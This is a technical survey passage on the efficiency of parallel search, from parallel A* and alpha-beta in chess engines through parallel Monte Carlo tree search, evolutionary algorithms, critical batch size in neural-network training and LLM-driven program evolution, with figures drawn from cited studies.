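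Parallel search should be more efficient on larger problems, because the processors can expand the necessary nodes in almost any order. If a million nodes have totals below the optimal cost, the best eight nodes on the open list are, for most of the search, all nodes that A* would also expand. Eight processors waste work mainly at the end, when few necessary nodes are left.

The measurements largely agree, although other losses can hide the effect. *A Survey of Parallel A\** (Fukunaga, Botea and colleagues, 2017) reports that a single open list shared by all processors causes little or no search overhead. But the processors have to queue for access to the list, so this method works well only if each expansion takes a long time. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (Burns, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) found that, on grid maps, the shared-list version was slower on eight threads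 than ordinary A\* on one.

Their own method divides the map into regions. Each thread gets exclusive access to a promising region and its neighbours for a while, so it rarely has to wait for the others. On maps of 25 million cells, the method ran more than six times faster on eight threads than ordinary A* on one. Very few of the nodes it expanded had totals above the optimal cost. Part of the shortfall from an eightfold speedup came from the hardware, since even separate searches slowed each other down by competing for memory access.

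Burns and colleagues also found cases where A* expands the fewest nodes but isn't the fastest. On one planning problem, A* took 118 seconds and their method took 40 seconds on a single thread. One reason is that their method keeps many short open lists instead of one long one, and short lists are quicker to update.

Another approach uses a hash function, which turns a description of a node into a seemingly random number, to assign each node to one processor. Each processor runs A* on its own nodes and sends any others it generates to the processors they belong to. Two processors therefore never expand the same node, which could happen if nodes were assigned at random. Kishimoto, Fukunaga and Botea (2012), in *Evaluation of a Simple, Scalable, Parallel Best-First Search Strategy*, tested this method on planning problems. On eight cores it ran between 3.8 and 6.6 times faster than ordinary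 A*.

They then tried 45 problems on a cluster with up to 2,400 cores. Ordinary A* would have run out of memory on the hardest ones, so they couldn't compare their search with it directly. Because A* must expand every node below the optimal cost, they measured what share of the expanded nodes were below that cost. With the fewest cores that had enough memory for each problem, nearly all of the searches wasted little work. On 13 of the problems, going from that minimum to 2,400 cores increased the number of expanded nodes by less than 10%.

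Problems that were small relative to the machine scaled much worse. One based on the card game FreeCell took 176 seconds on 12 cores, 11 seconds on 300 and 68 seconds on 2,400. A harder problem, which needed at least 600 cores, took 319 seconds on 600 and 104 seconds on 2,400, about three times faster on four times as many cores. On the problems that 12 cores could solve, 2,400 cores averaged 2.2% efficiency relative to 12. Much of that loss came from each core expanding nodes about 22 times more slowly, rather than from search overhead.

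Search overhead was very large for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. A core often expanded a position it had reached by a long route, then had to expand it again when another core sent it a shorter route to the same position. The cluster solved all five Sokoban problems with 1,200 cores but none with 2,400, because at least one core ran out of memory each time.

Parallel best-first search loses time to messages between threads and to expanding extra nodes, and reducing one loss can increase the other. With 16 threads, a hash function that scatters nodes evenly sends more than 90% of them to a different thread. Keeping neighbouring nodes on the same thread avoids most of these messages but may leave some threads with only unpromising nodes to expand. In the experiments of *On Hash-Based Work Distribution Methods for Parallel Best-First Search* (2017), the messages mattered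 as much as the extra nodes.

### How alpha-beta skips moves

Alpha-beta searches games in which two players take turns. Suppose a program is choosing a move for White and scores positions in pawns. It searches the first candidate move and finds that Black's best reply leaves White 3 pawns ahead. It then starts on the second move and finds a reply that leaves White only 2 pawns ahead. Black may have even better replies to the second move, but the first move is already better for White, so the program skips the remaining replies, which is called a cutoff.

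The cutoff depends on the 3 from the first branch. If another processor had started on the second move at the same time, it would have had nothing to compare the 2 with. It would have gone on through Black's replies to find the move's exact score, even though that score doesn't affect White's choice. Alpha and beta, the bounds that allow cutoffs, are the scores White and Black can already be sure of. The range between them is the search window, and a score outside it can't change the decision.

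Cutoffs can save an enormous amount of work. With 30 moves in every position, a search six half-moves deep (three by each player) has 30⁶ = 729,000,000 final positions, or leaves. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs only 53,999 of them, about 13,500 times fewer. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the general result in 1975. For *b* moves per position and depth *d*, as Leiserson (2018), in *Speculative Parallelism & Leiserchess*, gives it, the count is

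*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down.

The two terms correspond to two proofs. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good White move in each position, but it has to check all 30 of Black's replies. With three Black moves, that makes 30³ = 27,000 leaves. To prove that White can't get more, it needs one good Black reply to each of White's moves, which makes another 27,000. The proofs share one leaf, which the players reach if both always choose their best move.

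If the moves are in the worst order, alpha-beta may save nothing. Chess programs therefore search to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and use the best moves from each search to order the next. The shallow searches add little to the total work, because work grows so quickly with depth. Much of the benefit of feedback comes from this ordering, since a program that had the perfect order in advance could list the 53,999 leaves and evaluate them all at once.

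### Sharing alpha-beta among processors

The simplest plan is to give each of 30 processors one of White's 30 moves. If the processors don't share scores, each has to examine 27,899 leaves to evaluate its move, even with perfect ordering. One processor searching all 30 moves would examine 53,999 leaves, so using 30 processors gives a speed-up of only about 1.9. Together they examine about 837,000 leaves, more than 15 times as many.

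Another plan is to split the search window among processors. One might check whether the position is worth between 0 and 1 pawn to White, another whether it is worth between 1 and 2, and so on. A narrower window allows more cutoffs, but the processor with the correct range still has to prove that the score is neither higher nor lower, which requires evaluating all 53,999 leaves when the moves are perfectly ordered. *Parallel Game-tree Search* (Marsland and Popowich, 1984) cites a proof that this method cannot give a speed-up of more than about five, however many processors it uses.

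Finkel and Fishburn predicted a speed-up of at least √*k* with *k* processors for a method that divides the game tree among a tree of processors. This minimum grows without limit, but it allows efficiency to fall as processors are added. At exactly √*k*, efficiency would be 10% with 100 processors and 1% with 10,000.

A better method is to search the first move before its siblings. Once the program has a score for White's first move, it can reject each of the other 29 by examining only 900 leaves, again assuming perfect ordering. Marsland and Popowich apply the same rule at every level of the line of best play. The processors first follow that line to its end, then work back up, sharing out the alternatives at each level. With 29 processors and our 30-move tree, the stages take as long as examining 1, 1, 1, 30, 30, 900 and 900 leaves, for a total of 1,863. One processor would examine 53,999,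 so the speed-up is almost exactly 29, with no search overhead. Waiting for the first score adds very little time because the program can get it early.

Real move orderings are imperfect, so the processors do waste some work. "Young Brothers Wait", which Leiserson calls "Young Siblings Wait", applies the rule throughout the tree. If the first move at a position doesn't cause a cutoff, the program searches all the others in parallel. If the second move then causes a cutoff, a sequential search stops there, but a parallel search has already started on the other 28 moves and wastes the time it spent on them before aborting.

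Leiserson calls this speculative parallelism, which means doing work that a serial program might not do. He advises using it only if there is little other work to share and a good chance that the program will need the result. One refinement is to run in parallel only tests that take little compute, which check whether a move beats the best score so far without finding its exact value. The program then searches the few moves that pass, one at a time.

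These methods made moderate numbers of processors useful. The chess program in *Distributed game-tree searching* ran 5.67 times faster on nine processors, an efficiency of 63%, but each further processor added less speed. Its designers used additional processors as scouts, which looked further ahead for interesting features and reported them to the main search.

### Deep Blue and current chess engines

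IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 480 chess chips controlled by 30 general-purpose processors. One of those processors searched the top of the game tree and gave positions to the others, which searched a few levels further and left the remaining levels to the chips. In most positions where the order of moves mattered, the machine evaluated the first move before starting on the others.

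In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) compared a smaller, 24-chip version of the machine with a single chip. They had only indirect evidence for the full machine, so their figures for it are rougher.

| Machine | Forcing positions | Quiet positions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 chips | about 7 times faster (30% efficiency) | 18 times faster (75%) |
| 480 chips | about 8% efficiency | about 12% efficiency |

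A forcing position contains long sequences of checks, captures and threats that leave the opponent few sensible replies. Deep Blue searched such lines much more deeply than others. In one position from the 1997 match, a search with a nominal depth of 12 half-moves followed some lines to an estimated depth of 29 to 39. One move could therefore take far longer to search than its siblings, leaving the other chips idle. If that move came first, the other chips couldn't start on its siblings. Forcing lines are probably harder to order too, since a sacrifice may look bad until the search reaches the end of the line. In quiet positions, the branches are more similar in size, and the first score is less likely to change much.

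Idle chips probably accounted for most of the loss, judging by the machine's speed. At 2 to 2.5 million positions per second each, 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second. Deep Blue averaged about 100 million per second in forcing positions and nearly 200 million in quiet ones. Campbell and colleagues identify the processor at the top of the hierarchy as the main bottleneck. They also thought the parallel search could be better, but before the 1997 match they chose to work on how the machine evaluated positions.

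Stockfish, a leading chess engine, coordinates its threads much less. They all search the same position, largely independently, and share a table of results. When one thread reaches a position that another has already searched, it can use the stored score or try the stored best move first. Small differences in timing lead the threads into different parts of the tree. Osterlund explains in *Help with LazySMP* that this method worked badly when engines searched every move to full depth, because nearly all the extra positions were useless. Current engines search unpromising moves much less deeply, so extra threads are more likely to search important positions that would otherwise be missed. The threads also spend little time waiting for each other.

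The Stockfish project measures the benefit in playing strength. According to its page *Useful data*, eight threads gained 327 points over one thread on the Elo rating scale, in games with about ten seconds per player. One thread with eight times the thinking time was 66 points stronger still. The project calls this 83% efficiency, because 327 is 83% of the 393 points that a perfect speed-up would have gained. Deep Blue's figures concern speed, so they aren't comparable with this one. If each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points, eight threads are worth a speed-up of about 5.6, or 71% efficiency. Uski's *SMP SF Formula* quotes an earlier test, with games six times as long, in which efficiency measured by rating gain was 82%. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, removed the engine's limit of 1,024 threads.

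The loss from searching in parallel therefore depends on how much the result of one branch can reduce the need to search another. In a large A* search, most nodes must be searched whatever the other branches contain, so processors can share them with little waste. In alpha-beta, the score of one move can make almost all the work on another unnecessary. Good move ordering keeps the loss small by producing that score early, but it works less well in forcing positions, where the decisive result may come at the end of a long line.

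## Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta needs a way to score positions, and nobody had a good one for the board game Go. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, originally needed no scoring method. To judge a position, the program simulates a game from there to the end, often with random moves, and records who won. A single result is weak evidence, so the program runs thousands of these simulations and uses the results so far to decide where each new one starts.

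The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, with the current position at the root. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Select: starting from the root, the program chooses one move after another by a fixed rule until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: it adds a new position to the tree.
3. Simulate: it plays a game from that position to the end.
4. Back up: it adds the result to the record of every position on the path. Each record holds a number of visits and an average result.

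The best-known selection rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It gives each move the score

mean + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*),

where the mean is the average result of that move for the player making it, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to the position before it, and *c* is a constant. The program chooses the move with the highest score. The second term favours moves with few visits, and a larger *c* means more exploring. In effect, the program faces the slot-machine problem again at every position in the tree.

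Suppose a position has had 100 visits and *c* is 0.5.

| Move | Mean | Visits | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.7385 |
| B | 0.5 | 30 | 0.696 |
| C | 0.4 | 10 | 0.7393 |

The program chooses C, which has the worst record but the fewest visits. If the simulation is a loss, C's score falls to 0.69 and the program goes back to A. If it is a win, the score rises to 0.78 and the program tries C again.

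Dividing the simulations evenly, with 33 for each move, wastes simulations on bad moves and gives misleading averages. Suppose a move by White allows ten replies, and White wins 90% of the simulations after nine of them but only 10% after the tenth. With an even split, White's average is 82%, although a competent opponent would choose the tenth reply. UCT gives the tenth reply a growing share of the simulations, so White's average falls towards 10%.

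Averaging causes this second problem, so a program can also avoid it by backing up a different value. MaxBRUE, which Feldman and Domshlak introduce in *On MABs and Separation of Concerns in Monte-Carlo Planning for MDPs*, samples moves uniformly but backs up the value of the best move instead of the average.

### Three ways to share the work

If eight workers consult the table above at the same time, all eight choose C. A sequential search might go back to A after C lost once.

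The second worker doesn't have the result of the first simulation, but it can count that simulation as a visit because it has already started. If it does, C's score falls to 0.724 and the worker selects A, which now scores 0.739. If the other six workers each in turn count the simulations already started, they all select A as well.

An older remedy, virtual loss, counts each unfinished simulation as a loss until the real result arrives. In the example, this sends five workers to A, two to C and one to B. It spreads the workers out more, but it can drive them away from the best move.

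Programs can divide the work in three main ways. In leaf parallelisation, one worker selects and expands, and then all the workers run simulations from the same new position. This improves the estimate for that position, but the tree grows no faster than with one worker (*Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2021). In root parallelisation, each worker builds its own tree, and at the end the program adds up the results for each first move. In tree parallelisation, all the workers share one tree, usually with virtual loss.

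*Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, 2008) compared the three methods in the Go program Mango, on a 13×13 board with one second per move. The comparison used strength speed-up, which is how many times as long a single thread would need to play equally well. With 16 threads, a strength speed-up of 16 would mean that the parallel search played as well as a sequential search with the same total compute.

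| Method, 16 threads | Simulations per second | Strength speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 7.6 times as many | 2.4 |
| Root | 16 times | 14.9 |
| Tree, one thread at a time in the tree | 4.0 times | 2.6 |
| Tree, locking single positions | 8.0 times | 3.3 |
| Tree, with virtual loss | 9.1 times | 8.5 |

Leaf parallelisation was slow partly because every thread had to wait for the longest of the 16 games. It also wasted many games, since if the first eight simulations from a position are all losses, another eight add little. In tree parallelisation, virtual loss raised the strength speed-up from 3.3 to 8.5 but hardly changed the number of simulations, so most of that gain came from choosing better positions to simulate from.

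### When independent trees beat one tree

Root parallelisation did even better with fewer threads, reaching a strength speed-up of 3.0 with two threads and 6.5 with four. Four separate one-second searches therefore played better than one four-second search, even though the single search could use every earlier result.

This doesn't contradict the dominance argument, because a single processor could run the four short searches in turn and add up the results. But a single UCT search with Mango's settings was not the best way to use four seconds. Chaslot and colleagues suspected that it spent too long on moves that had looked good early on. Early errors differ between separate trees, so adding up the results reduces the effect of each error. Chaslot and colleagues expected the advantage of separate trees to shrink with more time per move. On a 9×9 board, root and tree parallelisation with four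 threads were about equally strong.

Mirsoleimani, Plaat and van den Herik (2015), in *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation*, tested this explanation in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. They first set *c* to zero, which turns off UCT's deliberate exploration, and ran 80,000 simulations. A single tree left many moves unvisited and visited others up to 4,000 times. Eight independent trees, with 10,000 simulations each, visited every move at least a few times and none more than about 2,400 times. Independent trees therefore explore more than a single tree does with the same *c*.

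They then played many small trees against one large tree with the same total number of simulations. When both sides used *c* = 1, the small trees were usually worse and at best equal. When the small trees used *c* = 0.1, which offsets their extra exploring, they won more than half the games in most cases, provided there were at least 32 of them and 262,144 simulations in total. But the large tree kept *c* = 1, and the experimenters didn't look for its best setting, so the small trees may have won only because the large tree was badly tuned.

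Other evidence that independent trees help at equal compute is weak. Fern and Lewis (2011), in *Ensemble Monte-Carlo Planning*, varied the number and size of trees. They found that multiple trees gave better results in the same time when each had its own processor, but they found no significant evidence of a gain on a single core. Steinmetz and Gini (2021), in *More Trees or Larger Trees*, also found that independent trees help in Go when time is short. However, each tree can be only as large as one worker can build. *Structured Parallel Programming for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017) describes a comparison in which a Go program sharing one tree among four to eight threads beat the same program with independent trees on 64 cores.

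### Counting unfinished simulations

*Watch the Unobserved* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a parallel search method that counts unfinished simulations as visits. One master process selects all the moves and backs up all the results, so its records are always current. The workers do the slower steps of expansion and simulation. With 16 workers, the search ran about 16 times faster than sequential UCT.

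They tested how much this speed-up lowers scores on 15 Atari games, with 128 simulations per move and 16 workers for each parallel method. The table gives average scores for four of the games. The last row gives the median, over all 15 games, of each method's score as a share of the sequential score.

| Game | Sequential | Counting visits | Virtual loss | Root | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 23,021 | 19,804 | 14,000 | 7,156 | 5,378 |
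| Road Runner | 52,300 | 46,720 | 24,680 | 38,300 | 25,452 |
| Breakout | 462 | 408 | 390 | 281 | 331 |
| Centipede | 652,810 | 1,163,034 | 439,433 | 184,265 | 162,333 |
| Median share | 100% | 89% | 75% | 72% | 68% |

Counting visits scored about a tenth lower than sequential search in a typical game. It did worse on nine games, equally well on two and better on four. The scores are noisy, so some of those wins may be luck. Root parallelisation does poorly here because it splits 128 simulations among 16 trees, leaving only eight for each.

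Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, ask when a parallel search becomes practically as good as a sequential one as the number of simulations grows. They measure the loss by excess regret, which is the parallel search's total regret minus that of the sequential search. They prove that this excess can shrink to zero on every problem only if, for each move in the tree:

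- the visit count used in the selection rule is at least the number of finished and unfinished simulations together;
- the mean used in the rule equals, on average, the mean that a sequential search would have after that same total number of simulations.

Counting unfinished simulations satisfies the first condition. They knew of no method that satisfied the second, which would require predicting the effect of results that haven't arrived. Meeting both doesn't guarantee success, because the proof shows only that the conditions are necessary.

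For a tree with a single layer of moves, counting visits provably keeps the excess loss below a bound proportional to *M*/√(ln *n*), for *M* workers and *n* simulations. Going from a thousand simulations to a million reduces this bound by only 29%. But the bound applies to the total excess loss over the whole search, so the excess loss per simulation soon becomes tiny.

They also tried to come closer to meeting the second condition. Their method stops sending workers to a move when the average number busy there is too high, and it combines simultaneous results from the same position into one. It ran 14.3 times faster with 16 workers than with one, an efficiency of 90%. It scored higher than four other parallel methods on 11 of the 15 Atari games, although its lead over simply counting visits was usually within the noise.

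Larger parallel searches can perform almost as well as sequential ones given equal compute. Yang, Aasawat and Yoshizoe (*Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design*, 2020) searched for molecules with a high score on a standard chemical benchmark. They compared many cores running for ten minutes with one core running for the same total number of core-hours. With 64 cores, the parallel search scored 9.03 and the sequential one 9.23. With 256 cores, the parallel search scored 11.46 and the sequential one, which took nearly 43 hours, scored 11.17. Both differences were well within the variation between runs.

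That result depended on how the workers communicated. An older method, which sent every result back to the worker holding the root, scored only 7.39 with 256 cores because messages overwhelmed that worker. Yang and colleagues let workers stay in a promising part of the tree and report back only when another part began to look better.

### Neural networks and batches

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go, combined tree search with neural networks. Its successors dropped simulated games from the search. Their network estimates the result from a position and how promising each move is. The search backs up the estimated result, and its selection rule favors moves that the network scores highly.

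A graphics processor can evaluate many positions almost as quickly as one. In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave (2021) measured a Go network evaluating 38 positions per second one at a time, 995 in batches of 32, and 2,345 in batches of 128. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) found that evaluating single positions with a very small network used less than 5% of an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It describes gathering batches of 64 to 256 positions with virtual loss as standard practice.

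To fill a batch from one tree, the program has to choose many positions before evaluating any of them. Cazenave played batched searches against sequential ones to measure the effect. The times below are for the network alone, calculated from the speeds he measured. The batched searches in the first two rows set each missing result to the move's current mean, which has the same effect as counting unfinished visits.

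| Batched search | Sequential opponent | Batched side's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 batches, about 180 positions, 0.3 seconds | 64 positions, 1.7 seconds | 31% |
| 32 batches, about 850 positions, 1 second | 64 positions, 1.7 seconds | 97% |
| 32 batches with further refinements, about 900 positions, 1 second | 512 positions, 13.4 seconds | 68% |

In the first row, the batched search lost most of its games despite evaluating nearly three times as many positions. In the second, it won almost every game while using less time than its opponent. Batching makes each evaluated position less useful, but the program can evaluate so many more per second that it plays better. Its strength also depends on how it fills the batches, and with virtual loss, a search of 32 batches won only 79% of games against the 64-position opponent.

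Neural networks also weaken two of the three ways of sharing work. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network normally gives the same answer every time it evaluates the same position. Leaf parallelisation then produces the same number 16 times, and root parallelisation produces nearly identical trees. The workers therefore have to share one tree, but wherever their paths overlap, they have to choose one after another to avoid picking the same positions.

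Oren and colleagues instead let each worker choose moves at random, with better moves more likely, so that all of them can choose at once. If two workers reach the same position, the program merges the duplicates so that the evaluation counts only once. This method matched or beat virtual loss in Go, chess, robot control and several puzzles. Most of these tests gave larger batches more evaluations in total, so they don't measure how much parallel search loses at equal compute. In one training experiment that came closer to an equal-compute comparison, a program that explored four paths at once but produced a quarter as many training positions did about as well as a sequential one.

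How much a batched search loses also depends on how many batches it gets. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program on eight graphics processors and then varied how many positions it evaluated at once. With 1,000 simulations per move:

| Positions at once | Elo rating | Match time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | about 18 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | about 3.6 minutes |
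| 16 | 2,778 | about 1.5 minutes |

The rating differences are within the margin of error. In a separate test, each doubling of simulations added about 81 points, so a loss of 45 points is roughly the gain from half a doubling. The match ran about 11 times faster, which leaves time for more than three doublings. With only 100 simulations per move, however, evaluating 16 positions at once lowered the rating by about 235 points. A search of 100 simulations in groups of 16 has only about six rounds to use feedback, compared with about 60 for a search of 1,000.

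Some programs can fill batches without losing any feedback. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) describes searches that evaluate every move from a position before going further. They can put all those moves in one batch, since the evaluations don't depend on each other. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't evaluate all the moves first, but it can fill a batch with positions from many games. While Braun's program trains, it plays many games against itself and can take one position from each, so the search within each game remains sequential. When it plays a single opponent, it has only one tree to draw from, so with larger batches it must choose more positions without the latest results.

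## Evolutionary search and batch size in gradient descent

Evolutionary algorithms work in rounds, called generations. The simplest kind keeps one candidate, makes λ altered copies of it, scores them all and keeps the best. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes a version in which the candidate is a string of *n* bits and each bit of a copy is flipped with probability 1/*n*. The best copy replaces the current string if it scores at least as well. When λ = 1, the search is fully sequential.

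In the OneMax problem, a searcher tries to match a hidden string of bits and learns after each guess how many are right. If the string has 100 bits, the searcher can score any guess, then flip its bits one at a time and undo each flip that lowers the score. This takes at most 101 evaluations, while drawing random strings until one matches takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on average.

Blind sampling does so badly because it makes no use of partial scores, so this gap doesn't measure the value of feedback. She could write down the first string and its 100 one-bit variations in advance, score them all at once, and work out the hidden string from the results.

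Feedback matters much more in the LeadingOnes problem, where the score counts only the correct bits before the first mistake, reading from the left. Each score shows where the first mistake is, so someone guessing a 100-bit string one guess at a time can correct that bit and guess again. This takes about 51 guesses on average and never more than 101. A batch of 1,024 guesses can try every pattern of the next ten bits, so ten batches are enough, but they use 10,240 guesses. A single batch would need 2⁹⁹ guesses to be sure of identifying the string.

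### How large a generation should be

The evolutionary algorithm is far less efficient than this methodical searcher because it flips bits at random and keeps no record of what it has tried. With λ = 1 and 100 bits, it needs on average roughly 1,100 evaluations for OneMax and about 8,600 for LeadingOnes. The LeadingOnes figure comes from a formula in *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018).

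Making several copies at once wastes little when improvements are rare. If only one bit of OneMax is still wrong, about one copy in 270 corrects it without changing any others. Ten copies made together then achieve almost as much as ten made in turn, because they will hardly ever include two successes. At the start, when about 50 bits are wrong, roughly 27% of copies are improvements, so a generation of ten contains two or three, and the algorithm throws away all but one.

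De Jong, Jansen and Wegener (2004), in *On the Choice of Offspring Population Size in Evolutionary Algorithms*, analysed where the waste begins. Up to a cut-off, a larger λ reduces the number of generations in proportion, so the total work stays of the same order. Beyond the cut-off, the total work grows. For OneMax, according to *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017), the cut-off is of order

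log *n* · log log *n* / log log log *n*,

which is only about 38 for a million bits, ignoring constant factors. LeadingOnes takes on the order of *n*²/λ + *n* generations, and therefore *n*² + λ*n* evaluations, so the waste becomes serious only when λ exceeds about *n*. On both problems, λ = 1 still needs the fewest evaluations.

Batches therefore make the evolutionary algorithm only slightly less efficient on LeadingOnes, although they make the methodical searcher much less efficient. She learns something from every guess. At least 99% of the algorithm's copies fail to improve the score, and it discards any information their scores might have held. Because it uses so little of the feedback, getting feedback less often has little effect on its efficiency.

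The best λ also changes during a search. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes a rule that doubles λ after every generation without an improvement and resets it to one after a success. On LeadingOnes, this rule keeps the number of evaluations at order *n*² but cuts the number of generations from order *n*² to order *n* log *n*. For 100 bits, it takes roughly 350 generations instead of 8,600, with at most about twice as many evaluations.

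In 2006, Olivier Teytaud and Sylvain Gelly studied a limit on very large generations in algorithms that only compare scores. If the algorithm uses only the identity of the best string, a generation of λ copies has λ + 1 possible outcomes, because either one of the copies wins or none does. The generation therefore supplies at most log₂(λ + 1) bits of information, which is 1 bit for a single copy and 10 bits for 1,023 copies. The limit is higher for methods that use the whole ranking, because λ copies can be ranked in many more ways.

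### When larger generations save work

OneMax and LeadingOnes have a single peak and exact scores. On harder problems, a larger generation can find a better answer for the same number of evaluations.

One reason is that a larger generation can help the algorithm avoid a low local peak. Suppose nine in ten improving copies lead towards a low hill and one in ten leads towards a higher one, and the copies leading to the higher hill score slightly better straight away. With λ = 1, the algorithm accepts the first improvement it finds, so it heads for the low hill 90% of the time. A generation with 20 improving copies has an 88% chance of including at least one that leads towards the higher hill, and the algorithm chooses such a copy because it scores best.

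Recombination, which mixes two candidates, can also make large generations worthwhile. One such algorithm first makes λ heavily altered copies of a candidate and keeps the best, which usually has a few good changes among many bad ones. It then makes λ mixtures of that copy and the original, taking most bits from the original, and keeps the best mixture. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) shows that the best mixture is often much better than the average one. With a well-chosen λ, which grows slowly with *n*, the algorithm needs fewer evaluations than the simple version with any λ. Larger generations also help the algorithm cope with noisy scores.

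By the dominance argument, the best sequential search could get these benefits too. The simple algorithm with λ = 1 does worse because it acts on each result too soon.

### Batch size in gradient descent

Training a neural network by gradient descent involves the same trade-off. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, estimates which small change to the weights would most reduce the error, and makes that change. The estimate is noisy because it depends on which examples are in the batch. The program can process the examples in a batch in parallel, but it has to take the steps in order. The number of steps, *S*, measures serial depth, and the number of examples processed, *E*, measures work.

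In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula that relates the two. They modelled the progress from one step with a batch of *B* examples as a fraction 1/(1 + *B*c/*B*) of what a noiseless estimate would achieve, where *B*c is a constant that depends on the noise. It follows that:

- the steps needed are *S* = *S*min(1 + *B*c/*B*), where *S*min is the number needed with no noise;
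- the examples needed are *B* times as many, or *E* = *E*min(1 + *B*/*B*c), where *E*min = *S*min · *B*c.

Multiplying the two excesses, *B*c/*B* and *B*/*B*c, gives

(*S*/*S*min − 1)(*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1.

The constant *B*c is the critical batch size. A program that uses it needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. For example, if *S*min is 10,000 and *E*min is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000:

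| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010,000 | 10.01 million |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Updating the weights after every example instead of every thousand halves the total work but takes 500 times as many steps. Increasing the batch size from 1,000 examples to 10,000 cuts the number of steps by less than half but takes 5.5 times as much work.

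McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale. The simple form of the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across single examples, summed over the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If the noise in one example's gradient is typically 30 times as long as the average gradient, the noise scale is 900 examples.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that this estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with a variant called Adam, and it assumes that the error has the same curvature in every direction. They instead measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved copies of two partly trained language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained them for another 2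 billion tokens at each batch size they tested. The critical batch size was the largest that did not noticeably worsen the loss, a measure of prediction error.

The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model didn't follow the same trend. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, but not an exact estimate.

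Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. The model reached a slightly lower loss than in the original run, with 43% fewer steps. Evolutionary search also benefits from small rounds early and large ones late. At the start, even a few examples or copies are enough to find a way to improve, so frequent updates are worthwhile. Later, the remaining improvements are harder to detect, so each update needs more examples or copies.

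Longer training runs can use larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size in tokens is about 22.9 · *D*^0.47 for *D* training tokens. For a billion tokens, it gives about 390,000 tokens per batch and 2,600 steps. For 100 billion, it gives 3.4 million tokens per batch and 29,500 steps, which is only about 11 times as many steps for 100 times as much data.

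The 2018 formula also implies that, for a fixed number of examples, a smaller batch never gives a worse result. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that later work distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. If an optimum exists, a batch can be too small as well as too large. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a large set of training runs with a law that has separate terms for steps and batch size, and the law correctly predicts how the optimal batch size grows.

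### Programs evolved by language models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces random bit flips with edits that a language model proposes based on earlier programs. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and a database keeps good ones for later prompts. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

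*AlphaEvolve* compares the full system with a version that gives the model the same starting program every time. The comparison covers this sphere problem and finding faster ways to multiply matrices, with three runs of each. At the same share of the compute budget, the full system did clearly better on both tasks.

Papers on similar systems report the same advantage. *CodeEvolve* (2025) finds that its full method beats repeated prompting on all the AlphaEvolve problems it tests. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving the programs, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few draws.

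But a proposal in an evolutionary search uses more compute than an independent sample. Its prompt contains the program to edit and often several others, whereas a sample's prompt contains only the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that a proposal used about six times as many tokens as a sample. They compared 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table gives the evolutionary score divided by the sampling score, as a range over the three methods.

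| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Gain from last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.4% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.6% |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.0% |
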